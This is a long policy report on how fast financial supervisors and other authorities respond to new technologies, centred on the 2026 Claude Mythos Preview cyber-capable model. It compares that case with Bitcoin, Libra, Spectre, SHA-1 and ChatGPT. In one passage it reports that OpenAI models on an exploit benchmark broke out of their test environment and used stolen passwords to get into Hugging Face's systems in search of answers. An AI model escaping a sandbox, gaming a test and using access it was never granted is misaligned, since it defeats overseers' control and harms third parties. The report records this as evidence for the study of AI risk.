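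For most of the authorities in this case, ChatGPT is still a better starting point than GPT-3. OpenAI at first gave GPT-3 only to approved developers, and ordinary people had no simple way to use it, so the Garante had few or no Italian users to protect in the summer of 2020. The main change in November 2022 was the number of people using the technology, which gives a supervisor reason to respond.

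For those who write laws in advance, the date of the GPT-3 paper is more revealing than that of ChatGPT's launch. The Commission published its proposal 328 days after the paper and did not mention such models. An expert who had read the paper might have told it that general-purpose programs were coming. The drafters were still among the few legislators anywhere who acted early, but ChatGPT overturned part of their design within 19 months of the proposal. This is another instance of Collingridge's dilemma, and Bengio and colleagues describe a similar "evidence dilemma" for AI.

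## Claude Mythos Preview, 2026

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it gave the model to about 50 organisations and said it did not plan a general release. Most supervisors had to respond to a tool they could not try, unlike ChatGPT, which OpenAI let anyone use on the day it was announced. They still moved quickly, and within two months authorities on five continents had told banks what they expected. By 5 December almost none had written a new rule, and newer models could do things Mythos had not managed in April.

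### What Anthropic announced

Anthropic announced Mythos, a general-purpose model, in *Project Glasswing* (2026). According to the announcement, the model's skill at attacking software comes from its general ability to write code and reason about it. Over a few weeks, the company had used it to find thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers did not know about. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security that many firewalls run on. It let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD by connecting to it. Another flaw was in a line of video-processing code that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting it.

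A flaw is of little use to an attacker without an exploit, a working method of taking advantage of it. *When machines attack* (Crisanto, Currat and Yong, 2026), a Financial Stability Institute paper, compares several models on a benchmark of 898 real flaws. The model receives evidence that a flaw exists and has to turn it into a working exploit. Mythos succeeded 157 times, compared with 15 for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next-best model at the time.

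Defenders and attackers can both use such a tool, so Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start. Under Project Glasswing it offered Mythos to 11 launch partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It promised up to $100 million of free use. By late May the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and on 2 June the company extended the project to about 150 more organisations (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

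Glasswing, like the Spectre embargo, gave selected companies time to make repairs. But the chip companies kept Spectre entirely secret in 2017, whereas Anthropic publicly announced the tool and withheld most of what it had found. More than 99% of the flaws had no fix yet.

### Why the announcement alarmed banks

Banks rely on the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use by criminals. When a software company publishes a fix, a bank usually tests it on a copy of its systems, then installs it on a quiet weekend. During those weeks, attackers can work out what the flaw was by comparing the program before and after the update. The European Systemic Risk Board's *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) describes how AI models can do this work automatically and shrink the time available for repairs from weeks to hours. The board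 monitors threats to the EU's financial system as a whole.

As a side effect of Glasswing, therefore, everyone else had to install an update whenever a partner found and fixed a flaw, and do so before attackers had studied it.

Many organisations were already falling behind on fixing software flaws. Crisanto and colleagues cite Verizon's annual study of data breaches, which found that organisations fully repaired only 26% of the critical flaws on a US government list in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier. Attackers got in through unpatched software in 31% of breaches, more than twice as often as with stolen passwords.

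Banks also share much of their software, so one flaw in a common operating system can expose hundreds of them at once. Shared cloud providers pose a similar problem. The ESRB added that small banks would carry a heavier burden, since some defensive costs are the same whatever a bank's size. Anthropic's own examples included a web browser flaw that could let a hacker's website read data from another site, such as the victim's bank.

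The heads of Citigroup, Bank of America, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo were among those at the Washington meeting on the day of the announcement, according to Bloomberg. Many of them were already in the city for an industry event, which made a same-day meeting easier to arrange. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase, the only bank among Glasswing's launch partners, could not attend. On 10 April Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, spoke about the danger on television, so the recognition lag was at most three days even if private meetings are excluded.

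### The responses in order

Most of the dates below come from Crisanto and colleagues.

| Date in 2026 | Days since announcement | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | 0 | US Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve chair warn bank chiefs in private |
| 10 April | 3 | Bank of Canada meets the country's main banks |
| 13 April | 6 | UK AI Security Institute publishes its test of Mythos |
| 24 April | 17 | South African Reserve Bank tells financial firms what it expects |
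| 30 April | 23 | APRA writes to Australian banks, insurers and pension funds |
| 8 May | 31 | ASIC, Australia's markets regulator, publishes an open letter |
| 15 May | 38 | Bank of England, FCA and UK Treasury issue a joint statement |
| 21 May | 44 | New York's financial regulator publishes guidance for times of heightened cyber threat |
| 22 May | 45 | Japan's financial regulator and central bank ask firms to take short-term measures |
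| 2 June | 56 | Hong Kong Monetary Authority sends banks a circular |
| June | 55 to 84 | US president signs an executive order that creates a clearing house for software flaws |
| 12 June | 66 | US government restricts foreign access to Anthropic's newest models |
| 1 July | 85 | US government lifts the restriction |
| 7 July | 91 | ECB writes to bank chiefs, and the ESRB publishes a warning |
| Late August | About 145 | Chair of the Financial Stability Board writes to G20 finance ministers |
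| 31 October | 207 | Deadline for banks to send the ECB their plans |

If the South African text counts as the first guidance from a financial supervisor, the guidance lag is 17 days. The Australian figure of 23 days overstates how quickly APRA reacted, because most of the work came before the announcement. APRA's letter reports the results of a review of firms' use of AI that, according to its press release, it carried out in late 2025. The letter mentions Mythos as one example of a wider concern.

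Britain's cybersecurity agency, the NCSC, advised defenders on 30 March to prepare for the most capable AI models, eight days before anyone outside Anthropic's circle knew what Mythos could do.

### An independent test in six days

Most supervisors knew the model only through Anthropic's account of it. The main early check came from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested the hacking abilities of AI models since 2023. It already had tests it could run on a new model.

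One of AISI's tests, "The Last Ones", is a simulated company network. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps, such as stealing passwords and moving from machine to machine, until it controls everything. AISI thinks a human expert would need about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. On average it completed 22 steps, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6.

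AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself, but could not tell whether well-defended ones were at risk. The simulated network had no staff watching for intruders, and the test did not penalize the model for actions that would normally set off an alarm. Mythos also got stuck in a second simulation, of a power plant.

These first results probably understated the model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) points out that the Glasswing partners received a much stronger version than the early one used in some of the first comparisons. When AISI later tried the stronger version, it completed the company network test in 6 of 10 attempts and the power plant test in 3 of 10. Even a quick, independent evaluation can therefore describe a version that is already out of date.

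### Old frameworks, applied faster

Crisanto and colleagues reviewed how financial authorities in 11 jurisdictions responded. Their main finding is that authorities reinforced their existing rules on cyber risk and operational resilience and wrote almost no new ones. The authorities did want firms to act faster than before.

Supervisors everywhere gave much the same advice. They told boards to treat AI-assisted attacks as a strategic risk, and told firms to install fixes sooner, prepare for successful break-ins, and find out which suppliers they could not do without. For firms that use autonomous AI agents themselves, Crisanto and colleagues see a need for a few additions, including a list of the agents in use, records of what they do, human approval for important actions, and a reliable way to stop the agents.

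Several authorities changed how they work rather than their rules. BaFin, the German supervisor, set up a division for short, targeted inspections of banks' computer systems, because full inspections take too long to keep up with events. Hong Kong and Singapore each created a task force through which banks and officials share information about attacks. New York's guidance lists the release of more dangerous AI models among the developments that can create a period of heightened threat, so the regulator can presumably apply it to the next model.

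The finding deserves some caution. Three people at an institute that trains supervisors wrote the paper, and they thanked the authorities they covered for comments on it. They chose places that had responded, so the paper cannot show how many supervisors did nothing. China, whose regulators usually act by issuing binding notices, is not among the 11 places covered.

There is little doubt that no new rules had been issued, because some authorities said so directly. APRA stated that it was "not proposing to introduce additional requirements at this stage". The rule lag for banks is right-censored at 242 days, meaning that no rule had been issued by then, which in APRA's case was a choice.

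### What the ECB asked banks to do

The most demanding of the letters came from the European Central Bank, which directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area. Buch (2026), chair of the ECB's Supervisory Board, wrote to their chief executives on 7 July in *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, asking each bank to assess without delay how the new threat affected it. Each bank had to submit an action plan by 31 October, 116 days after the letter, with specific measures, the money and staff for them, the people responsible, and dates.

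The plan had to cover six areas. The first four were for the short term:

- **Exposed systems.** Banks should list all their software, including components from outside, and protect whatever faces the internet first.
- **Faster repairs.** They should scan for flaws more often and prepare for many more updates. Their procedures should allow urgent fixes to go through quickly.
- **Detection.** They should watch access records and network traffic more closely and consider AI tools for defence, with human oversight.
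- **Management and suppliers.** Boards should check that budgets and staffing are sufficient, and banks should find out whether their suppliers are ready to repair flaws faster.

The other two were longer-term. Banks should replace systems that no longer receive fixes and divide their networks so that an intruder in one part cannot easily reach the rest. They should also practise recovering from fast, widespread attacks and share information with each other. Buch advised them to assume that attackers will get past the outer defences.

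Suppose a bank's contract with its payment software supplier gives the supplier 30 days to install a fix. That may have been acceptable when attackers needed weeks to build an exploit. The ECB now wants the contract to provide for faster fixes, and the bank is fully accountable for the risk even though the supplier causes the delay.

Very little of this was legally new. DORA, the EU's digital resilience law, already required banks to manage software flaws, test their defences and control their suppliers. Buch wrote that its requirements "remain highly relevant and valid" and told banks to deal at once with weaknesses that earlier inspections and a 2024 stress test revealed. The ECB could therefore ask for plans three months after the announcement without waiting for legislators. A supervisor with no such law would have had to rely on banks' general duty to operate safely.

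The ESRB noted that existing regulation also slows urgent repairs, because it requires banks to test and approve changes to their systems. The faulty Spectre and Meltdown updates of 2018 showed why this testing is needed. Buch asked for change procedures that allow rapid repairs while keeping systems stable, but she did not say how much testing a bank may skip. Each bank has to decide that itself, and its supervisor may question the decision after an outage.

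To make room for the extra work, the ECB postponed its annual questionnaire on technology risk from September 2026 to February 2027 and offered to consider delaying other inspections case by case.

### Does restating an old expectation count as an update?

One test of a new text is whether it required anything more of a bank that already met every existing expectation on 6 April. The ECB's letter passes because it required even such a bank to make a fresh assessment and submit a plan by a fixed date. Hong Kong's circular also passes because it told banks to review their defences on the assumption that attackers now work at the speed and scale of machines.

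ASIC's open letter does not clearly pass the test. ASIC wrote that the new models "do not change the fundamentals of good cyber resilience" and asked firms to discuss the letter internally, which an exemplary firm could have done in an afternoon.

APRA's letter is harder to classify because it left the law unchanged but made it easier for an inspector to criticise a board that has ignored AI. APRA had long expected boards to manage technology risk in general, and the letter spelled out what that means for AI. *APRA's AI letter* (Nixon, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026), from the law firm Clayton Utz, describes the letter as the regulator's first published expectations of boards that deal specifically with AI.

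There is a good case for repeating warnings. If organisations repair only a quarter of the critical flaws on an official list, they are failing to act on warnings they already have. A reminder from the supervisor can help a bank's security staff get money and attention from its board, whereas a new rule on patching would have taken years to reach the same people.

Supervisors told banks to repair flaws "faster" but rarely said how fast, so a bank could not clearly fail to meet the expectation. The most concrete text came from a British group of banks and officials that the Bank of England co-chairs. In its voluntary June guidance, the group anticipated that repair times would shrink from weeks to days and in some cases to hours. By August, after a series of meetings with firms, ASIC and APRA were reporting that the industry needed to move from awareness to action, which suggests the letters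 of April and May had worried firms without yet making them much safer.

### Was the alarm justified?

Anthropic sells AI models, and having one that is too dangerous to release is good advertising. Crisanto and colleagues note the accusation that Anthropic deliberately amplified fear to attract attention to its products. They cite the *Financial Times*, which reported that in 2026 Anthropic had used the word "risk" 336 times and "vulnerability" 128 times, compared with 30 and 10 times for OpenAI. These counts are thin evidence, because a company that has just found thousands of vulnerabilities has reason to mention them, and the counts aren't adjusted for how much each company published.

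Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, examined the claim in June. It assessed finding flaws and exploiting them separately. For exploits, it combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and found Mythos roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead of the same trend.

The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. In May, 21 large organisations reported 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline. But the Glasswing partners had up to $100 million of free computing, so they may have searched much harder. In curl, a widely used program for transferring data, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, but the maintainers had already checked the code with other AI tools. Its main advantage in finding flaws may be that it raises fewer false alarms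 than earlier models, since it can test a suspected flaw by trying to exploit it.

Epoch AI concluded that the model's abilities were more than hype. Its doubts concern the model's ability to find undiscovered flaws, which matters less to banks because their systems had always had such flaws. Banks were worried that attackers would turn known flaws into working attacks before anyone could install the fixes, and the evidence for a jump is strongest for that ability.

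Sceptics also pointed out that OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public on 23 April, only 16 days after the Mythos announcement. It scored nearly as well as Mythos on many tests, and no catastrophe followed. This is a fair objection to the most dramatic predictions, though GPT-5.5 had safeguards against misuse, and a few weeks without a catastrophe is weak evidence. The release also shows how short Anthropic's head start was, since a model not far behind Mythos had been on general sale for a week when APRA's letter came out.

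The US government was unlikely to be helping Anthropic with a marketing campaign, because the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk and Anthropic was fighting that decision in court during the week of the bank meeting. People familiar with the meeting told Bloomberg that Powell's presence showed the concern was about the financial system, not the Pentagon dispute.

### A clearing house and an export ban

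In June the US government went beyond warnings when President Trump signed an executive order creating Gold Eagle, a clearing house to coordinate how government and industry find, confirm and repair software flaws. The order also gives operators of critical infrastructure, including banks, more access to the government's cybersecurity tools. It does not require AI companies to get a licence or approval before releasing a model.

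A clearing house suits the problem that Glasswing created because it can merge duplicate reports and set priorities. Without one, if three partners find the same flaw in a free program that two volunteers maintain, the volunteers have to check three reports and may not know which banks and power companies need the fix first. But a clearing house can also leak, and its list of unrepaired flaws in critical software would be extremely valuable to a spy.

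The export ban was a quicker and cruder measure. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, to the general public with safeguards against hacking. It also gave selected defenders a less restricted version, Claude Mythos 5. Three days later the government issued an export-control directive because it feared that people could bypass the safeguards and use Fable 5 to find software flaws.

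Crisanto and colleagues write that Anthropic cut off foreign users, while the ESRB reported that Anthropic had suspended access for all customers to comply. The ESRB's account fits better with the Commerce Secretary's subsequent decision to let about 100 vetted American organisations, including banks, use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic then added a safeguard that met the government's concern, and access resumed on 1 July, after 19 days.

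The directive was the fastest binding measure in this case, coming 66 days after the Mythos announcement and three days after the release of Fable 5. Like Italy's order against ChatGPT, it applied existing powers to one company, which changed its product to get it lifted.

The ban also affected foreign banks. Anthropic had opened Glasswing to organisations in more than 15 countries on 2 June, and ten days later they lost access without warning. On 24 June, while the ban was still in force, an APRA official warned Australian firms that AI created a "sovereign access" risk, meaning that another country's government could cut them off from something they depended on. European officials had the same worry. At first neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had given EU institutions access to its restricted models, and the ESRB now advised those institutions not to count on early access in future.

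Events also moved faster than the ESRB's publications. The ESRB adopted its warning on 25 June and published it 12 days later. Its longer report, dated July, still described Project Glasswing as effectively halted, although the ban had ended on 1 July.

### What the models did in the meantime

Between the Mythos announcement and the ECB's letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, a version of it for security work, and the first GPT-5.6 models, while Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In May AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models can reliably complete was doubling about every 4.7 months, compared with its previous estimate of eight months. At the newer rate, that length would have grown by about 75% in the 116 days that banks had to write their plans.

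In July, OpenAI tested its models on the exploit benchmark described earlier, with its usual safeguards switched off. Instead of solving the problems, the models broke out of the test environment through a previously unknown flaw, guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers, and got into that company's systems with stolen passwords and other flaws. Crisanto and colleagues treat this as early evidence that abilities seen in laboratory tests carry over to real systems, but note that the public does not get models without the usual safeguards.

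In August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the "Critical" level in its safety rules. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. Outside testers were less impressed at first. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, found that the model's abilities did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

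Meanwhile, AISI had spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, and the NCSC had reviewed its design. Unlike "The Last Ones", Zero Energy has strong security controls and no deliberately planted weak point. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, gives the results.

| Simulated network | Model | Complete successes |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (weakly defended) | Mythos Preview, first test | 3 of 10 |
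| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, later test | 6 of 10 |
| Zero Energy (hardened) | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours and $168 of computing, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Henry de Zoete, who heads AISI, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." A model first beat the hardened network 232 days after one first beat the weak network.

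The conditions still favoured the attacker, because AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration mistake gave the models more initial access than intended. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra was almost perfect at several attack skills but avoided detection only 52% of the time, hardly better than the model before it. That weakness makes the ECB's advice on monitoring look particularly sound.

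The result weakens the claim ASIC made in May that the fundamentals have not changed. The evidence at that time concerned networks with poor security, and the obvious remedy was to do the basics properly. Zero Energy follows many of the practices that supervisors recommend, and two models got through it every time.

Criminals have so far mostly used simpler methods. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. By 24 November, the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The attackers were using cheap open models or illegally resold access, and none of the weaknesses they exploited were new.

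The old advice is right against those attackers, and the banks that followed it are better protected. It may not be enough against someone using a model like GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards. The NCSC responded to the December result at once with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which told organisations to reassess their resilience. The deadline for the largest euro area banks' plans had fallen 31 days earlier.

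## What makes institutions fast or slow

Within seven months of the announcement of Mythos, the largest euro area banks had to tell the ECB how they would respond to it. The last users of SHA-1 will have had nearly 26 years to replace it.

### The cases side by side

Two of the six cases include two announcements each, so the table has eight rows. Delays of up to two years are in days and longer ones in years. The authority or text that ended each delay is in brackets. "Over" marks entries where no rule had come by 5 December 2026.

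| Announcement | Recognition lag | Guidance lag | Rule lag | Application lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin, 2008 | 2.6 years (US senators) | 4.4 years (FinCEN) | 5.1 years (China) | 16.2 years (MiCA) |
| Libra, 2019 | 0 days (ministers) | 122 days (G7 report) | 4.0 years (MiCA) | 5.0 years (MiCA) |
| Cloud concentration, from 2006 | About 7 years (ENISA) | 11.8 years (EBA) | 16.8 years (DORA) | 18.8 years (DORA) |
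| Spectre and Meltdown, 2018 | 0 days (US-CERT) | 1 day (alerts) | Over 8.9 years | No rule to apply |
| Attack on SHA-1, 2005 | At most 393 days (NIST) | 393 days (NIST) | Over 21.8 years for private firms | 25.9 years (NIST's full retirement) |
| Shor's algorithm, 1994 | 20.7 years (NSA) | 29.7 years (NIST) | 31.6 years (US order to agencies) | 41.1 years (last federal systems) |
| ChatGPT, 2022 | 65 days (EU commissioner) | 604 days (NIST) | 222 days (China), 561 days (EU) | 258 days (China), 2.7 years (EU) |
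| Mythos, 2026 | At most 3 days (White House adviser) | 17 days (South Africa) | Over 242 days for banks | 207 days (plans for the ECB) |

For Libra, Spectre, ChatGPT and Mythos, an official commented within 65 days and some authority published guidance within two years. Binding rules took longer. Of the five announcements that have led to a binding rule, only ChatGPT led to one in under three years. Replacing technology that people already use takes longest, and takes decades for cryptography.

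Institutions do not always respond in the same order. China had a binding rule on chatbots more than a year before NIST published its advice on them. Responses to the cloud and Shor's algorithm were slow in every column, so a long wait for rules does not always follow a quick first response.

The table also makes institutions look faster than they typically are, because nearly every cell records the first authority anywhere to act. A bank customer in a country that acted tenth would wait much longer.

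### Legal powers already held

Italy's privacy regulator restricted ChatGPT 120 days after its release, using a law already in force. The EU adopted the AI Act 561 days after the release, even though a draft already existed when ChatGPT came out. FinCEN only had to explain how its existing regulations applied to bitcoin exchanges. The ECB could demand plans from banks because DORA already required them to manage software flaws.

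But authorities often leave their powers unused. French and German regulators did not restrict ChatGPT, although they had the same privacy law as Italy. The British Treasury could designate critical cloud suppliers from June 2023, and its first designations took effect 1,110 days later. US regulators had been able to examine banks' computer suppliers since 1962, yet they published their first joint statement on the cloud more than six years after AWS opened.

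Existing law seems to determine how soon an authority could bind anyone. It says much less about how soon the authority will try.

### One decision-maker or many

A single official can decide in a day. The president of the Italian regulator signed the ChatGPT order alone, and the US government restricted exports of Anthropic's models three days after the release of Fable 5. The Basel Committee, which works by consensus, took 1,374 days to go from a statement on crypto to a standard. JEDEC's members took almost ten years to agree on a defence against Rowhammer.

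Large groups can be quick. The G7 working group reported on Libra in 122 days, and the European Parliament and 27 governments amended the AI Act in 231 days, while the OCC, a single agency, took 1,435 days to give its examiners a framework that covered chatbots.

Disagreement over who will pay probably affects an institution's speed more than the number of participants does. The G7 governments all disliked Libra, and many companies and national authorities were not ready for the AI Act's original deadline. JEDEC's members were rivals, and any defence would have cost some of them more than others.

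Rules that one official can issue alone can also be revoked without a vote. President Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI 448 days after it was issued, whereas repealing the EU's AI Act would take another vote of the European Parliament and the member governments.

### A named sponsor

Three of the quickest changes in company behaviour came from firms that officials could call or threaten, whereas nobody could put similar pressure on the Bitcoin network. Visa, Mastercard and Stripe left Libra after 115 days. OpenAI met Italy's terms in 29 days, and Anthropic added the safeguard that ended the export ban in 19 days.

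A named sponsor did not ensure that officials noticed a technology, since Tether and AWS had named sponsors too. Officials issued guidance fastest on Spectre and Meltdown. That guidance covered what users should install and did not depend on the chip makers' compliance.

Having a sponsor helps explain whether a response works, but only weakly explains when it starts. SHA-1 on the web supports this, since it had no owner NIST could summon and websites gave it up only when browser makers forced them to.

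### Demonstration or forecast

Officials tend to respond faster once people are using a technology. Shor's algorithm required quantum computers that did not yet exist, and officials said little about it in public for two decades. Bitcoin drew little official attention until drug dealers began using it. Two senators complained within a week of reading about that trade. ChatGPT drew a reaction from regulators that GPT-3, a similar technology with few users, had not.

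Institutions sometimes act before any harm occurs or without having used the technology, however. Libra never launched, yet its announcement drew the fastest political response of all. The EU adopted DORA 1,041 days before the AWS outage of 2025. NIST told agencies to abandon SHA-1 signatures 393 days after a theoretical attack, but took 2,121 days to announce full retirement after researchers published a real collision. Few of the supervisors who wrote to banks about Mythos had used it.

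Officials seem to respond when they expect an effect soon. A working demonstration can convince them that one is coming, and so did Facebook's two billion existing users. This would also explain why stricter deadlines followed estimates of a smaller quantum computer, although nobody had built one.

### The cost of replacing what is installed

Cryptography has the longest application lags in the table. It is built into card terminals, aircraft, passports and software that nobody maintains. Spectre allows a cleaner comparison because the same flaw had two kinds of remedy. Companies sent out updates within days, but owners got circuit changes only when they bought new machines.

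The cost of replacing existing systems cannot explain why institutions are slow to start. Bitcoin was barely in use in 2009, when rules would have been easiest to introduce, yet nobody wrote any. Waiting made the later task bigger, just as the Basel Committee's task grew when stablecoins reached about $300 billion.

Change is also easier when one organisation controls the product. Google could switch Chrome to post-quantum key agreement by itself, but moving to post-quantum signatures requires thousands of organisations to act together.

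### Advance notice

Anthropic discussed Mythos with US officials before the release, and the Treasury Secretary met bank chiefs on the day of the release. The NSA published its advice on the cryptographic weaknesses that AI found in 2026 at the same time as the weaknesses were disclosed. In both cases, officials had done some of the work before the public announcement.

CERT/CC had no advance notice of Spectre and Meltdown and still published advice within a day, though it soon had to change it. Intel had about seven months and still issued faulty microcode, so advance notice does not guarantee quality. There is no record of the South African Reserve Bank being briefed early on Mythos, and it wrote to financial firms after 17 days.

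Notice probably improves a text more than it hastens it.

### Which explanations the cases cannot separate

Eight announcements are too few to test six explanations, especially when the proposed causes often occur together. Libra, ChatGPT and Mythos were all recent, had a famous American sponsor and received heavy press coverage. Emergency powers usually belong to one official, so Italy's speed could be due to its law or to its short chain of command. Products that are expensive to replace often also require many organisations to act at once.

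Comparing cases that share most of their features is more useful. Italy and Germany had the same law and the same chatbot, so the difference in their responses must come from the authorities. The contrast between Libra and Tether suggests that expected scale matters. The same standards body published standards for post-quantum key agreement and signatures on the same day, but key agreement has spread much faster. Even these pairs differ in more than one respect, since Facebook, which proposed Libra, was also unpopular with politicians.

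It is tempting to conclude that authorities have been getting faster, since first guidance took 4.4 years for Bitcoin and 17 days for Mythos. There are at least four other reasons for the difference:

- Later clocks often start at a product launch, while earlier ones start at a technical paper. Counted from the article that made Bitcoin a practical problem, FinCEN took 656 days, close to the 604 that NIST took after ChatGPT.
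- More authorities now follow technology, and the first of many to speak will speak sooner than the first of a few.
- Supervisors could answer Mythos by restating rules on cyber risk that they had spent years writing. Nothing comparable existed for bitcoin.
- Any slow responses to Mythos still lie in the future.

Spectre does not fit the trend. In 2018, agencies issued alerts about it within a day because warning people about flaws was already their daily work.

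### How long rules and standards normally take

Much of the delay has nothing to do with new technology. *Federal Rulemaking* (2009), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, followed 16 randomly selected rules from initiation to publication. They took just over four years on average, with a median of about three and a half. The slowest, on medicine labelling aimed at doctors, took nearly 14.

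| Agency | Rules in the sample | Average time from start to final rule |
|---|---|---|
| Securities and Exchange Commission | 4 | Just over 1 year |
| Department of Transportation | 4 | Just over 3 years |
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | 4 | About 5½ years |
| Food and Drug Administration | 4 | About 7 years |

GAO traced the variation to the complexity of the subject, changes in managers' priorities and the number of reviews. Agencies could move faster when a law or a court set a deadline. The economic importance of a rule did not explain most of the difference, and some minor rules took as long as major ones.

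The sample is small, and GAO warned that it did not represent all agencies or all rules. Other counts are roughly similar. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) reports a study by Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, which found that an economically significant rule took about two and a half years from its first listing in the official agenda, and that EPA rules took almost four. GAO's *Aviation Rulemaking* (2001), which covered 76 significant rules, found that the process varied widely even within one agency.

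These figures leave out part of the rule lag. GAO started counting when an agency began work on a rule, and officials told the auditors that staff had sometimes worked on the subject for years before that. A rule lag also includes the time before anyone decided to act.

The time before a formal proposal is often the largest part of the delay. The EU took between 2.2 and 3.1 years to get DORA, MiCA and the AI Act from proposal to adoption, which is ordinary by American standards. But MiCA was adopted 14.6 years after the Bitcoin paper, and more than four-fifths of that time passed before the Commission proposed it. The share is even higher for DORA, counting from the opening of AWS. If MiCA's delay is counted from the Libra announcement instead, the share is only about a third, because the Commission was already working on crypto.

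Public consultation takes up less of the time than its critics suggest. In GAO's 16 cases, about three-fifths of the time passed before the agency published a proposal for comment.

Standards bodies set themselves similar timetables. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) lets its committees choose a schedule of 18, 24 or 36 months, counted from the day members approve a project. An earlier ISO planner listed 36 months as the default. The two longer schedules both reserve about 13 months for translation, voting, comments and publication, so a committee that chooses 24 months instead of 36 mainly gives up drafting time.

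ISO and IEC, its sister body for electrical standards, automatically cancel a project that has not reached the final approval stage after 36 months, with one possible extension of up to 12 months. Before a project starts, though, a committee may study the subject for 24 months as a preliminary item, and members then normally have 12 weeks to vote on whether to go ahead. A standard that used every allowance would reach the final approval stage after a little over six years.

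An ISO project starts only if two-thirds of the voting members approve and at least four or five of them, depending on the committee's size, promise to provide experts. A subject that interests few members never becomes a project, however important it is to outsiders. The Commission gave the European standards bodies 23 months to write standards on high-risk AI, which was close to ISO's middle schedule. The request was unusual mainly because the law behind it was still changing. JEDEC took ten years on Rowhammer and NIST took eight on post-quantum cryptography, both longer than ISO would normally allow, though only NIST was running a public contest for most of that time.

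### What supervisors are able to see

Lack of expertise is another common explanation. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, draws on a survey of 130 central banks and financial regulators, along with financial firms and AI suppliers. Only 20% of the authorities had reached an advanced stage of using AI, compared with 40% of the firms. Asked what held them back, 48% of the authorities cited a lack of training, 47% a lack of talent and 45% their technology.

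Supervisors also collect little information about the firms they oversee:

| What authorities were asked about | Collect data now | Have no plans to within two years |
|---|---|---|
| How widely firms use AI | 24% | 43% |
| Dependence on outside AI suppliers | 18% | 45% |
| AI-related cyber risks and defences | 13% | 44% |
| Markets moving together because of AI | 5% | 57% |

Reuters' *Global regulators trail banks in AI as Mythos raises oversight concerns* (2026) presented the survey as a reason to doubt that authorities could monitor models like Mythos. The doubt is reasonable, but the survey measured capacity, not speed, and the authorities that replied may differ from those that did not. A third of regulators in richer countries were at an advanced stage, compared with a tenth in emerging and developing economies.

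The cases suggest that limited technical capacity does not delay a first letter. Supervisors on several continents wrote about Mythos within weeks, and they did not need to test the model to advise repairing flaws faster. Capacity matters more for a letter's content. The UK's AI Security Institute could publish its own test results after six days because it had the staff and simulated networks ready. Authorities without them had to rely on Anthropic's account or the institute's.

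Zhang (2025), in *From innovation delta to regulatory singularity*, adds two causes of delay to the gaps in knowledge and technology. Firms change their products continuously while rules change only at intervals, and digital services cross the borders and sectors that divide regulators' responsibilities. Zhang, a co-founder of the Cambridge centre, thinks that speeding up existing processes, through shorter consultations and quicker licensing, will not be enough. Divided responsibility explains the cloud case well, since no bank supervisor could see the shared dependence, but it explains Bitcoin less well, because FinCEN was clearly responsible for anti-money-laundering rules from the beginning.

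### Six AI milestones in four jurisdictions

An analysis published online in 2026 tried to measure the delay for AI alone. It covered six milestones in language models, self-driving vehicles and protein structure prediction, including ChatGPT, GPT-4 and AlphaFold 2. It checked for a response to each in the United States, the European Union, Britain and China up to the end of 2025, giving 24 combinations of milestone and jurisdiction.

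The study uses three dates: the milestone (T0), the first formal recognition by a government (T1) and the first binding rule (T2). Recognition lag is T1 − T0, as in this report. The study's "response lag" is T2 − T1. A negative recognition lag means a government had a relevant text before the technology appeared.

China was the fastest of the four jurisdictions on every milestone for which any of them had a rule. It took 5.0 months after GPT-4, 8.5 after ChatGPT and about nine and a half for self-driving vehicles, for which the United States took two years. The median total lag was 10.2 months in China and between 32.1 and 62.2 months in the EU. The United States and Britain never reached a median, and no jurisdiction had a binding rule aimed at AlphaFold 2. The analyst concluded that governments usually recognise a capability quickly but take a long time to make law, and that existing law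 was the most consistent predictor of a short delay.

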